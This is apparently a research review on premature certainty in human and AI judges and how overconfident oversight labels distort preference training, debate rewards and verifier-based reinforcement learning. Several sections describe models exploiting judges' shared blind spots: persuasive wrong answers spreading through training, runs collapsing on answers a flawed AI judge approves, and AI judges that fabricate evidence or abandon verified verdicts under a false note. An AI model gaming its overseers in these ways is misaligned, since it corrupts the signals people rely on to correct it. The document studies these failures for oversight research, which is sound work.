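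Assistants that listen to a consultation and make suggestions during it could interfere with a doctor's reasoning at any point. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, tested one that made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information, and reports a sign of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (January 2026) looked for signs that doctors in real clinics were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not tell the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor might write the same notes whether she made up her mind on reading the report or after examining the patient.

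Doctors can also settle on their own diagnosis and disregard better advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with the model took slightly less time per case (519 seconds against 565), but that difference could be due to chance. Some of them may not have known how to question the model, and others may have stopped looking for alternatives before they consulted it.

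## Surveys and recordings of jurors during trials

A juror's work is much like a debate judge's. She starts out knowing little or nothing about the case, hears two advocates argue for opposite verdicts, often for days, and then has to decide who is right. But unlike the New York judges, who could leave when they thought they knew the answer, she has to hear the whole trial even if she makes up her mind on the first morning.

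According to *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado*, American courts also usually forbid jurors to deliberate until they have heard all the evidence, the closing arguments and the judge's explanation of the law.

Nobody asks real jurors during a trial how confident they are, and researchers can seldom check the verdicts against a known correct answer. Research on jurors can therefore help show when opinions form and how often they change, but not how much confidence the evidence justified.

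### The claim that 80% of jurors decide after the opening statements

Many American trial lawyers believe that jurors decide almost at once. De Armas (2020), in *A mind is a terrible thing to change*, says that countless articles and seminars cite "studies" in which 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening statements. Crump (2026), in *Beginning the Trial Without Becoming an Outlaw*, quotes a handbook that gives a lower figure of 30% to 75%, and The Conversation's *What I teach Harvard Law School students about opening arguments* gives 65% to 75%.

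De Armas traces the claim to a single book, *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel. Zeisel later called the claim a hoax. An editor's note in Crump's article quotes Zeisel's reply that he and Kalven never asked the question, and that the words "opening statement" appear nowhere in their book. He suspected that lawyers had garbled a different finding, that the first ballot in the jury room almost always predicts the verdict. Jurors cast that ballot after they have heard the whole trial, so the finding is not evidence that they decided at the beginning.

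One experiment did produce a figure close to 80%, though it doesn't mean what the lawyers take it to mean. In *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare*, Diamond (2006) describes a simulated death penalty hearing in which she and her colleagues asked mock jurors for their verdict after each stage. About 70% kept the verdict they had favoured after the opening statements, and another 12% changed it but later changed back. So 82% ended with the verdict they had favoured before hearing any evidence.

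With only two verdicts to choose from, about half would have matched by chance. The prosecutor's opening had also previewed his evidence accurately and fairly completely, so a juror could listen carefully to all of it and have no reason to switch. Although most jurors had picked a side early, 94% changed either their verdict or their confidence in it at some point, so few had stopped responding to the evidence.

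The result also depends on the case. In three of four other simulated trials that Diamond cites, jurors were more likely to change the verdict they had favoured after opening statements than to keep it. In interviews with jurors from real civil trials, 63% said they had still been neutral after opening statements.

### When jurors lean, waver and settle

The largest surveys of real jurors also contradict the 80% claim. *The Timing of Opinion Formation by Jurors in Civil Cases* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2000) used answers from 1,385 jurors in 172 Arizona civil trials. After the trial, the jurors said when they began to lean towards one side, whether and when they changed their minds, and when they finally decided. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) analysed a later survey of 3,497 jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC.

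*Speaking rights* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman, 2002) describes an experiment that allowed some Arizona juries to discuss the evidence during the trial. The table shows when jurors in each group said they had begun to lean toward one side.

| Began to lean during | Civil, discussion allowed | Civil, discussion forbidden | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | 10% | 9% | 9% |
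| Evidence | 41% | 44% | 53% |
| Closing arguments or judge's instructions | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Discussions during the trial | 7% | 6% | – |
| Final deliberation | 21% | 23% | 20% |

We can compare these answers with three accounts of how jurors form opinions. Trial lawyers expect most jurors to begin leaning toward one side during the opening statements. Judges' instructions imply that jurors suspend judgment until deliberation. Psychologists think jurors weigh evidence as it arrives and try to fit it into rival stories about what happened, an account summarised in *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials* (Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, 2003).

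More jurors began to lean during the evidence than at any other stage, which best fits the psychologists' account. The judges' account fits final decisions better. Waters and Hans report that 46% of the civil jurors made up their minds during deliberation, by far the most common answer. There is no matching figure for criminal jurors because the survey's advisers urged the researchers not to ask them, worried that the answers could lead to challenges to verdicts.

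Most jurors also changed their minds at least once. In the criminal trials 62% did, most often during deliberation (24%) or the prosecution's evidence (18%). In the table of civil jurors in *Speaking rights*, the row labels have almost certainly shifted by one line. The table lists only 2% to 4% of jurors as never having changed direction, and it shows 22% of the no-discussion group changing direction during discussions that the court had forbidden. With the labels moved back, about 39% never changed direction and 61% did, nearly the same as in the criminal trials.

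Jurors who formed opinions early often had good reason to. In the Arizona survey, jurors began leaning toward one side and made up their minds sooner when the case was simple, and later when the evidence was evenly balanced. Those who voted for the defendant also made up their minds sooner. The plaintiff presents evidence first and has to prove the claim, so if that evidence is weak, a juror may not need to hear the defence. Jurors with more education began leaning earlier than others but changed their minds more often, so leaning early did not mean a juror was unwilling to reconsider.

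Deliberation changed many jurors' opinions, but the verdict usually matched the majority on the first vote. Criminal juries convicted 89% of the time when a large majority first favoured conviction, and acquitted 87% of the time when a large majority first favoured acquittal. Some jurors who joined the majority were not persuaded. About one in ten of all jurors (351 of 3,497) said they would have reached a different verdict alone, and 269 of these went along with the majority anyway. (At least one such juror sat on 38% of juries, which the article's abstract misreports as over a third of jurors.) A panel of people judging an AI debate could likewise return a unanimous verdict while some members still had doubts.

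### Letting jurors discuss the case before it ends

In 1995, Arizona began allowing civil jurors to discuss the evidence during breaks, as long as all of them were present and reserved judgment on the outcome. Critics feared that jurors who voiced an opinion would find it harder to abandon, and that this would favour plaintiffs, who present their evidence first. Supporters replied that jurors could correct each other's misunderstandings before these affected how they heard the rest of the trial.

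To test the reform, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues randomly assigned 85 trials to allow discussion among jurors and 76 to forbid it. They found no difference in when jurors formed their opinions or how often they changed their minds. Judges' assessments of the evidence matched the verdict in 82% of the trials that allowed discussion and 86% of those that forbade it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

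The two groups differed less in practice than the rules intended. Of the juries allowed to talk, 31% reported no discussions, while 14% of the jurors told not to talk admitted discussing the case with other jurors. If discussion causes some people to decide early, this overlap would have made the effect harder to detect.

One result is consistent with the critics' worry. Arizona requires only three quarters of a civil jury to agree, and 49% of the juries barred from discussion were unanimous, compared with about 32% of those allowed to talk. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance. It is evidence against the fear that early discussion would give a whole jury the same bias, but we would expect it if jurors took opposing positions early and then defended them. The researchers attributed the extra conflict to other causes, such as complex cases and domineering jurors. Complexity can't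 explain the gap, though, because the cases without discussion were slightly more complex. But if discussion had entrenched jurors, those allowed to talk should have reported changing their minds less often than those who were not, and they did not report this.

Recordings can show what jurors said at the time, but they are very rare. According to *Jury Decision Making* (Devine and colleagues, 2001), researchers taped several federal juries in 1955, and the resulting protest led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room. Arizona's Supreme Court made an exception for Diamond and colleagues, who filmed 50 civil juries in Tucson, 37 of which could discuss the evidence during the trial.

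The researchers looked for "verdict statements", in which a juror said before deliberation what the outcome should be. A remark that a driver "seemed to be driving fast" counted only if the juror added that the driver was therefore at fault. "$6,000 seems reasonable to me" counted as a statement about damages, but an objection to giving the plaintiff "a whole lot of money" didn't, because it named no amount. The researchers separately recorded remarks such as "Hey guys, we made up our minds", as signs that jurors considered the question settled but hadn't said which side they favoured.

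Some jurors made verdict statements early, despite the instruction to wait, but Diamond and colleagues warn against treating every such statement as a commitment. A juror may be trying out an idea, and saying it aloud lets the others challenge an opinion they might not otherwise hear. The recordings also cannot show whether speaking made a juror's opinion firmer, since in a one-sided case she might have reached the same view in silence.

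The comparison between juries is also weak. Some of the most complex cases went to the discussion group for reasons other than chance, so the researchers left eight cases out of their main analysis. That left 30 juries that could discuss the evidence and only 12 that couldn't, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

The recordings support the claim that jurors can correct each other's mistakes. In five long, complicated trials, the researchers checked 244 exchanges in which jurors had asked about or disagreed over a fact. The jurors reached the correct answer in at least 216 of them and clearly ended with a wrong one only once. Most of the rest were impossible to check or got no reply. In one exchange, a juror said a man had no knee problem before his accident, and others worked out from the records that he did.

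But 64% of the exchanges in these trials were about what to infer from the facts, such as whether a witness was credible. Jurors can check their notes to settle what a witness said, but not whether to believe her. Discussion could therefore remove factual errors while leaving jurors just as overconfident about what the facts mean.

### How sure early-leaning jurors were

The surveys depend on jurors' own accounts, which may place the forming of an opinion too late or too early, and nobody knows which error is larger. Diamond points out that jurors may hide behaviour that a judge has told them to avoid, so some may have claimed to keep an open mind for longer than they did. Jurors also know how the trial ended, which can make the verdict seem inevitable in hindsight and lead them to remember forming their opinion earlier than they did.

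The figures for opening statements are also low partly because those statements are short. The more ordinary trials that Diamond and colleagues filmed averaged 17 hours. If the openings took one of those hours, they made up 6% of the trial, yet about 9% of jurors in the surveys began to lean during them. An hour of opening statements may well sway more jurors than an average hour of the trial, even though most jurors start leaning later.

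A juror who starts leaning may be only 55% confident, and neither survey asked how sure jurors were at that moment. But how often they changed their minds limits how sure they should have been, because a rational person at credence p has at most a 2(1 − p) chance of ever returning to 50%. Since 62% of the criminal jurors changed direction, their credence when they first leaned should have averaged at most 69%, and they were overconfident if they felt surer than that. This assumes that they remembered their changes of mind accurately and that a change meant switching sides or at least becoming undecided.

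Even a slight leaning toward one verdict can distort how a juror interprets later evidence, and telling jurors not to decide early doesn't reliably prevent this. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reports that 75% of the students in Carlson and Russo's mock trials showed some distortion, even after watching a video that asked them not to reach hasty conclusions.

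The criminal survey asked jurors how certain they had been at the jury's first vote, and the average answer was 5.7 out of 7. Waters and Hans don't report how many of the jurors who answered 7 later changed their vote. If many did, that would suggest that jurors can be too certain even after hearing all the evidence. Some would have changed their vote only to give in to the majority, but the survey also asked each juror what verdict she would have reached alone, which could help to identify them.

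## Calculations and training experiments on distorted oversight signals

An overseer who becomes certain too early can affect many of an AI system's later answers, because the system learns from her judgments. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments enter every stage of alignment training, yet researchers have hardly examined the cognitive properties of those judgments. Nobody appears to have trained a system on judgments from people who were certain too early and compared it with a system trained on better ones. For now, we have to calculate the effects from the formulas that trainers use, or infer them from experiments in which a computer program or another AI system made the mistaken judgments.

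### From a stated credence to a score gap

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties the gap between two answers' scores to the probability p that a person prefers the first:

score gap = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A model that exactly fits a judge's credence of 88% scores her favoured answer 1.99 points above the other. If she states 99%, the gap is 4.60, and if she states 100%, no finite gap fits. In the New York experiment, judges who finished a human debate at 95% or more were right 88% of the time, so a gap of 4.60 would be more than twice what their accuracy supports.

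The trained system then learns to give high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the optimal solution to this problem. With a penalty of strength τ, the odds of giving the first answer instead of the second grow by a factor of e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between their scores. When τ is 1, a label of 88% multiplies those odds by 7.3 and a label of 99% multiplies them by 99. When τ is 0.5, the factors are 54 and 9,801, so a weaker penalty magnifies the exaggeration. These calculations apply to a model that fits a single judgment perfectly, which trainers try to avoid.

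Most annotators only pick an answer, and a model trained to fit a single choice treats it as a label of 100%. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that existing methods typically assume the same level of confidence behind every preference. Asking a few more people helps only a little. If each annotator has an 80% chance of preferring answer A, three of them will all choose A about half the time, and the label will still be 100% even though none of them was certain.

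Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that labels of 100% are especially dangerous for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the system on preferences without first building a reward model. With such a label, DPO's best solution never produces the rejected answer, however strong the penalty. In ordinary RLHF, the penalty still works because trainers keep the reward model from fitting its data perfectly. This keeps the differences between its scores finite, a protection that DPO lacks. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds that right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem often share much of their text, so driving the probability of the wrong one towards zero can also damage the right one.

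Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proposed remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. The table shows how far each method would shift the log-odds of the favoured answer, assuming a penalty of strength 1 and two answers that come up equally often.

| Label | Shift under Bradley–Terry | Shift under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
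| 88% | 1.99 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No finite value | 0.50 |

Overstating 88% confidence as 99% raises the shift by 131% under Bradley–Terry and by 29% under IPO. IPO limits the effect of overstatement, but it also gives little extra weight to a judge's 99% confidence when it is fully justified.

### When softened labels help

A softened label replaces a bare choice with a target between 0% and 100%. The simplest kind gives every choice the same target. A target of 90%, for example, caps the Bradley–Terry gap at 2.20.

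Trainers can also take the target from a vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained on the share of annotators who chose each answer with models trained only on the majority's choice. If four out of five annotators choose A, the vote-share label is 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, and the majority label is 100%. But if one persuasive opening speech misleads all five into choosing A, both labels are 100%, and the vote share can't reveal the mistake because it only measures disagreement.

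If the target is the judge's own credence, her overconfidence passes directly into the label. A reward model may still learn to rank answers correctly, though, if every judge overstates her preferences by about the same amount. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports experiments on reward models trained with graded preferences, in which systematically shifting the grades hardly changed performance, while replacing labels with random ones gradually reduced it. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was still 80% when a quarter of the labels were random, and fell to 53%, close to chance, when all of them were.

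Softening can even count the same doubt twice. Suppose judges are right 88% of the time, and a reward model trained on many similar pairs of answers can't distinguish the pairs they misjudged and learns the average label. The table gives the calculated score gap in favour of the correct answer.

| Label on the judge's choice | Model fits one correctly judged pair | Model averages over many pairs |
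|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1.99 | 1.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.92 |
| 100% | No finite value | 1.99 |

If judges are right 88% of the time and label every choice 99%, the correct answer's average label is 0.88 × 99% + 0.12 × 1%, or 87%. This is close to the judges' accuracy because their wrong judgments offset the exaggerated labels. Labelling every choice 88% lowers the average to 79%, which understates their accuracy.

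Overstated credences therefore do the most harm when a model fits individual judgments closely, or when the mistakes cluster in cases the model can distinguish from the rest. If judges are always wrong about one such kind of case, no correct judgments offset the errors, and a 99% label gives the wrong answer the full 4.60.

### What a debater earns for a rebuttal

In debate training, the judge's credence also determines what the debaters learn. Suppose an honest debater has a rebuttal with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the judge will update on it correctly. The reward the debater gains by making it depends on how sure the judge already is of the other side, and on the formula that turns her credence into a reward.

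| Credence in the honest debater's answer | Gain if the reward is the credence | Gain if the reward is its logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 80% | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| From 10% to 31% | 0.21 | 1.62 |
| From 1% to 3.9% | 0.03 | 1.96 |

Suppose the opening statements have left the judge's credence at 1%. If the reward equals her credence, a rebuttal adds a tenth of what it would have added at 50%. Kenton and colleagues' rule, which splits the reward in proportion to votes, works much like this. Under the log reward that Michael and colleagues used, the rebuttal adds more than it would have at 50%. But if the judge has stopped listening or ended the session, it adds nothing under either rule.

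Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe a common training method that rescales small rewards. The system makes several attempts at a task, and the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. A difference of 0.03 can then count for as much as a difference of 0.30, provided nothing else varies. With a human judge, something else usually does vary, and random variation of a few percentage points in her reports would obscure the 0.03 difference. When she ignores every rebuttal, all the attempts earn the same reward and the system learns nothing from them.

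A log reward has its own drawbacks. If the judge is 99% confident in the wrong answer, the honest debater scores −6.64, compared with −3.06 if the judge had reported 88%, so the judge's overconfidence more than doubles the penalty for telling the truth. The debaters' incentives are also unequal. When the rebuttal raises the judge's credence in the honest debater's answer from 1% to 3.9%, credence in the opponent's answer falls from 99% to 96.1%. The opponent loses only 0.04, which gives it little reason to reply. If the credence comes from eight votes, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a debater with no votes would score minus infinity, so trainers would have to set a minimum score.

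These results are all calculated, and the closest experiment used debaters that were not being trained. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI system proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another accepted or criticised it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's performance. A judge who stops after the opening statements might therefore do almost as well in a single debate. But debaters who learn over many sessions that nobody will hear a rebuttal may start to write misleading openings, which the experiment did not test.

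### Random errors and shared errors

If three judges are each right 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 96% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 88% of the time, and adding more judges like them won't help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. A correlation of about 0.44 between the errors of any two judges would produce that result.

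Training can make a shared error much more common. Suppose 40% of a system's answers are correct, 59% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but begin with an argument that immediately makes judges certain. The judges approve 88% of the correct answers, 12% of the ordinary wrong ones and 99% of those with the persuasive opening. After each round, the trainer adjusts the system to produce each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judges approved it.

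| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Persuasive wrong answers | Answers the judges approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1% | 43% |
| 1 | 81% | 2% | 76% |
| 10 | 92% | 8% | 89% |
| 20 | 79% | 21% | 90% |
| 30 | 54% | 46% | 93% |
| 50 | 10% | 90% | 98% |

In this invented example, the judges start out 87% accurate, and for ten rounds the training seems to work. Approval keeps rising while the answers get worse. The judges approve answers with ordinary mistakes less often than correct ones, so those mistakes do no lasting damage. The persuasive opening spreads because the judges approve answers that contain it more often than correct ones.

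A premature judgment could be a random or a systematic error. A judge who reports 99% confidence because she wants to go home makes a fairly random one. Judges who decide after the opening statements reward whatever makes an opening convincing, and if the same things convince most people, the error is systematic and a system can learn to supply those things. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain will be ones reviewers tend to miss. The paper also warns about overseers who combine many findings. Ten papers that all suggest a system is safe may depend on one shared assumption, and an overseer who treats them as independent will be far too confident. The paper's argument is about future systems, and it does not measure how often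 this happens.

### Training runs with mistaken judges

Researchers have compared random and shared errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or an AI judge marks each answer right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of mistaken marking and concluded that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number.

When the errors are random, they shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by a factor of

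J = 1 − (share of wrong answers approved) − (share of right answers rejected).

A judge who makes each kind of mistake 12% of the time has a J of 0.76, so by this formula learning should slow by about a quarter. Some systems have tolerated much more error in experiments. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when every reward was correct. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%.

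In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors. They trained two models to add several decimal numbers, a task where the right answer is always known, and built different faults into the checker. Random mistakes delayed learning but hardly changed the models' final performance. Consistent mistakes that rejected correct answers had the same effect, since the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them.

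The model suffered lasting damage when the checker consistently approved certain wrong answers. In runs where it accepted any answer containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. The model improved for a while and then stalled if the word was associated with good arithmetic, but it got much worse at arithmetic if the word was associated with bad habits. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in one such run ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker.

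Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first but did more harm, apparently because it pushed the model steadily in one direction. If human judges behave similarly, a small shared bias could matter more than a larger amount of carelessness.

Replacing the faulty checker with an accurate one for one step in ten prevented most of the stalling, but preventing collapse required doing so for one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept producing whatever had fooled the faulty checker and combined it with correct work.

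Egashira and colleagues designed the faults in their experiments, but models have also found weaknesses in ordinary judges. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed after the model found answers that the AI judge wrongly approved. In another experiment, a weak AI judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

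Mistakes that a model can't exploit also harm training. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had given. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose. Even 20% to 30% did measurable harm, and the researchers found no safe level.

The more reassuring results may depend heavily on the use of Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from this family. One Qwen model gained 21 points on a mathematics test after training with completely random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct ones, but it may have seen many of the test questions before. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science but did worse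 with 50% wrong labels on graph problems. It also tested rewarding a model for its own certainty, with no outside judge, and the model collapsed under long training.

The accuracy a judge needs probably varies too. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with AI judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The New York judges fall between these levels, having been right in 84% of human debates, but the tasks are too different for that figure to predict what training on their verdicts would do.

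### Weighting and filtering labels by confidence

If confident judgments are more accurate, giving them more weight should improve the training data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) tested this with a small language model in place of a human annotator. The researchers trained the model on 30% of the human preferences in a data set, had it label the remaining pairs, and gave each label a weight of 2p − 1, where p is the model's probability for its choice. The weight therefore rises from 0 when the model is evenly split between the two options to 1 when it is certain.

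Larger models trained on the weighted labels did better, on average, than models trained on all the human labels. Weighting also worked better than filtering to the most confident 30% of labels. A separate reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than those of its earlier version 72.3% of the time with weighting and 68.5% of the time with filtering. The researchers ran each comparison once, and the scores came from another AI system, not from people.

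The result is weak evidence about human confidence. The small model agreed with human annotators on only about 65% of pairs, so many of the pairs were probably close calls, and weighting may have helped by discounting them. The model also derived its confidence from patterns in thousands of preferences, whereas a judge forms a credence after one round from a single reading. Afzali and colleagues call their weight well calibrated, but scaling a number to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't show that it matches how often the labels are right.

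The benefit of weighting depends on whether confident judges are more accurate, and human experiments have produced conflicting results on this. Suppose half of all judgments come with a credence of 99% and half with 70%. The table shows the share of the total weight that goes to correct judgments under each method.

| How often each half is right | Equal weights | Weights of 2p − 1 | Only judgments at 95% or more |
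|---|---|---|---|
| Confident 88%, others 70% | 79% | 83% | 88% |
| Confident 50%, others 54% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

Weighting helps in the first case and hurts slightly in the second. Even in the first case, confident mistakes rise from 6% to 8.5% of the total weight, while unsure mistakes fall from 15% to 8.7%. If the confident mistakes have a common cause, such as a persuasive style, training could amplify them even though the labels are better on average.

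Filtering is riskier than weighting because it discards everything below a threshold. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a checker for which only 25% to 39% of approved answers were correct. Using its approvals as weights improved training in all 15 comparisons, while using them as a filter made training worse.

Some methods filter preference pairs by the confidence of the model being trained. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) drops a pair from one stage of training unless the model's score gap passes a threshold. A model that has learned a mistake that annotators share will be confident about it, so pairs with that mistake will pass. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever annotators disagree, so it does not reduce the reward for mistakes that all annotators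 make.

Trainers could also assess the annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to people who answer inconsistently and to questions whose answers change with the wording, but warns that excluding them may discard valid judgments. This would catch careless annotators but miss someone who consistently falls for the same kind of opening. AISI raises the possibility of giving less weight to poorly calibrated people. That addresses premature certainty more directly because it relies on a judge's record rather than how sure the judge feels, but building that record requires enough questions with known answers.

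### Recalibrating credences afterwards

Trainers can correct confident judgments instead of discounting them. A common method divides every log-odds by a constant called a temperature. Dividing by 2.3 turns a stated 99% into 88%, which would match the accuracy of the New York judges' most confident verdicts. But it also turns 80% into 65%, and in human debates those judges were already underconfident below 90%. Their stated confidence would need a correction that lowers the top of the scale and raises the middle. Different people may also need different corrections. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a separate temperature for each group of annotators with similar values, and notes that people who filter labels by confidence often don't model calibration across such groups.

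Recalibration reduces the damage from each confident mistake but doesn't show which judgments are mistaken. It lowers every 99% credence to 88%, whether the judgment is right or wrong. If all the judges make the same mistake, the wrong answer still scores higher, by 1.99 instead of 4.60. Trainers also can't recalibrate a choice that comes without a credence.

Recalibrating the judge's credences partly restores a debater's reward for presenting an overlooked rebuttal. If recalibration converts the judge's 1% to 12%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the recalibrated figure to 20%, a gain of eight points instead of the three without recalibration. Someone whose credence was really 12% should move to 35%, a gain of 23 points, so recalibration restores only about a third of the proper reward. It restores none of the reward if the judge has stopped listening.

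Trainers also need data to make the correction. They would have to check about 450 judgments stated at 99% to learn that such judgments are right 88% of the time, give or take three points. That figure may go out of date as the system changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the same AI checker correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Gupta and Joshi also report that a method for correcting known error rates failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers had supplied the true rates.

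### Whether AI judges escape the problem

AI judges don't get bored or have to leave, but being told that an expert disagrees can still make them give up a correct verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI system had completed a task. Each judge assessed the same work with and without a note saying that an expert had already reviewed it and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it.

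In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work because the note said it was incomplete. Some deference to an expert is reasonable, since a judge cannot know that the note is false, but it is much harder to defend after the judge has itself verified the result.

Brown and colleagues had other AI models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's earlier run and classify what had gone wrong. Sometimes the judge investigated less than in the earlier run and stopped at the first sign that supported the note, which closely resembles premature closure in a doctor. In other cases it made up evidence. Both failures were more common in two openly available models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, than in the two Claude models. In 67% to 75% of their overturned verdicts, the Claude judges investigated properly, reached the right conclusion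 and then deferred to the note.

Making judges work longer would probably not help all of them. The Claude judges were more likely to change a correct verdict after taking more steps, while the other two judges were less likely to. These are only correlations, and harder cases may have needed more steps.

A one-line instruction not to trust earlier verdicts worked better. With one of the Claude judges, it cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. A second pass that reviewed only the judge's negative verdicts preserved nearly all the corrections, but it reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned only to 16%.

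Brown and colleagues recorded verdicts, not credences, so their experiment can't show whether the judges that stopped early were also nearly certain.

AI judges can also neglect to check what a debater tells them. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, adding a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and debate made no difference. Those two judges checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony.

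## Trials of ways to ask for a judgment while evidence is still coming in

An organisation can weight or recalibrate a judgment after an overseer gives it, and it can also change the question it asks her. Psychologists and economists have compared many ways of asking, mostly with people predicting football scores or temperatures, or guessing which urn an experimenter had picked. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people who judge AI outputs to different forms of question. The recent experiments on AI arguments each used only one way of asking for confidence, so any advice for overseers has to come from studies of other tasks.

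### Five forms the question can take

Suppose an AI system has written a program, and an overseer is partway through a debate about whether it works.

| Form | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Does the program work, yes or no? |
| One credence | What is the probability that it works? |
| Range | Out of 100 tests, what are the lowest and highest numbers it could realistically pass, and how sure are you that the true number lies between them? |
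| Full distribution | What is the probability that it passes 0–50 tests, 51–80, 81–99, or all 100? |
| Credence and expected change | What is the probability that it works, and how likely are you to be at 70% or lower after the next round? |

If a question has only two possible answers, a single credence already gives the full distribution. Ranges and distributions can add information only when the question has more than two possible answers or asks for a quantity. Asking how many tests the program will pass turns a yes-or-no question into one about a quantity, but a program can pass 99 tests and still be useless to the customer.

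An overseer could also give a range for her credence, such as 70% to 95%, but nobody could score it, because no true credence is ever revealed to compare it with. The last form in the table can be scored, because the next round shows whether she moved. Under the no-drift rule, a judge at 96% can consistently give at most a 13% chance (0.04 divided by 0.30) of being at 70% or lower after the next round. If 20% of a large group of judges at 96% ended up there, their 96% was too high, whatever the right answer turned out to be. Nobody seems to have tried this form of question, which might also prompt a judge to think about what the other side has yet to say.

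### Ranges and full distributions

When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true value, the ranges usually contain it much less than 90% of the time. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, instead had people give a probability for every possible interval. Someone predicting a temperature would give one probability for 40–49°F, another for 50–59°F and so on, adding up to 100%. The researchers then built a 90% range by taking the most likely interval and adding its neighbours until their combined probability reached 90%.

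| What people estimated | People | Direct 90% ranges that contained the truth | Ranges built from distributions that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, a month later | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The distributions did better because they were wider; their midpoints were no closer to the truth. In the test about presidents, the average range doubled from 18 years to 36. People who had filled in distributions for eight presidents also gave wider direct ranges for the next eight, averaging 21 years compared with 16 for people who began with direct ranges. Haran and colleagues took this as a sign that the exercise had changed how people thought.

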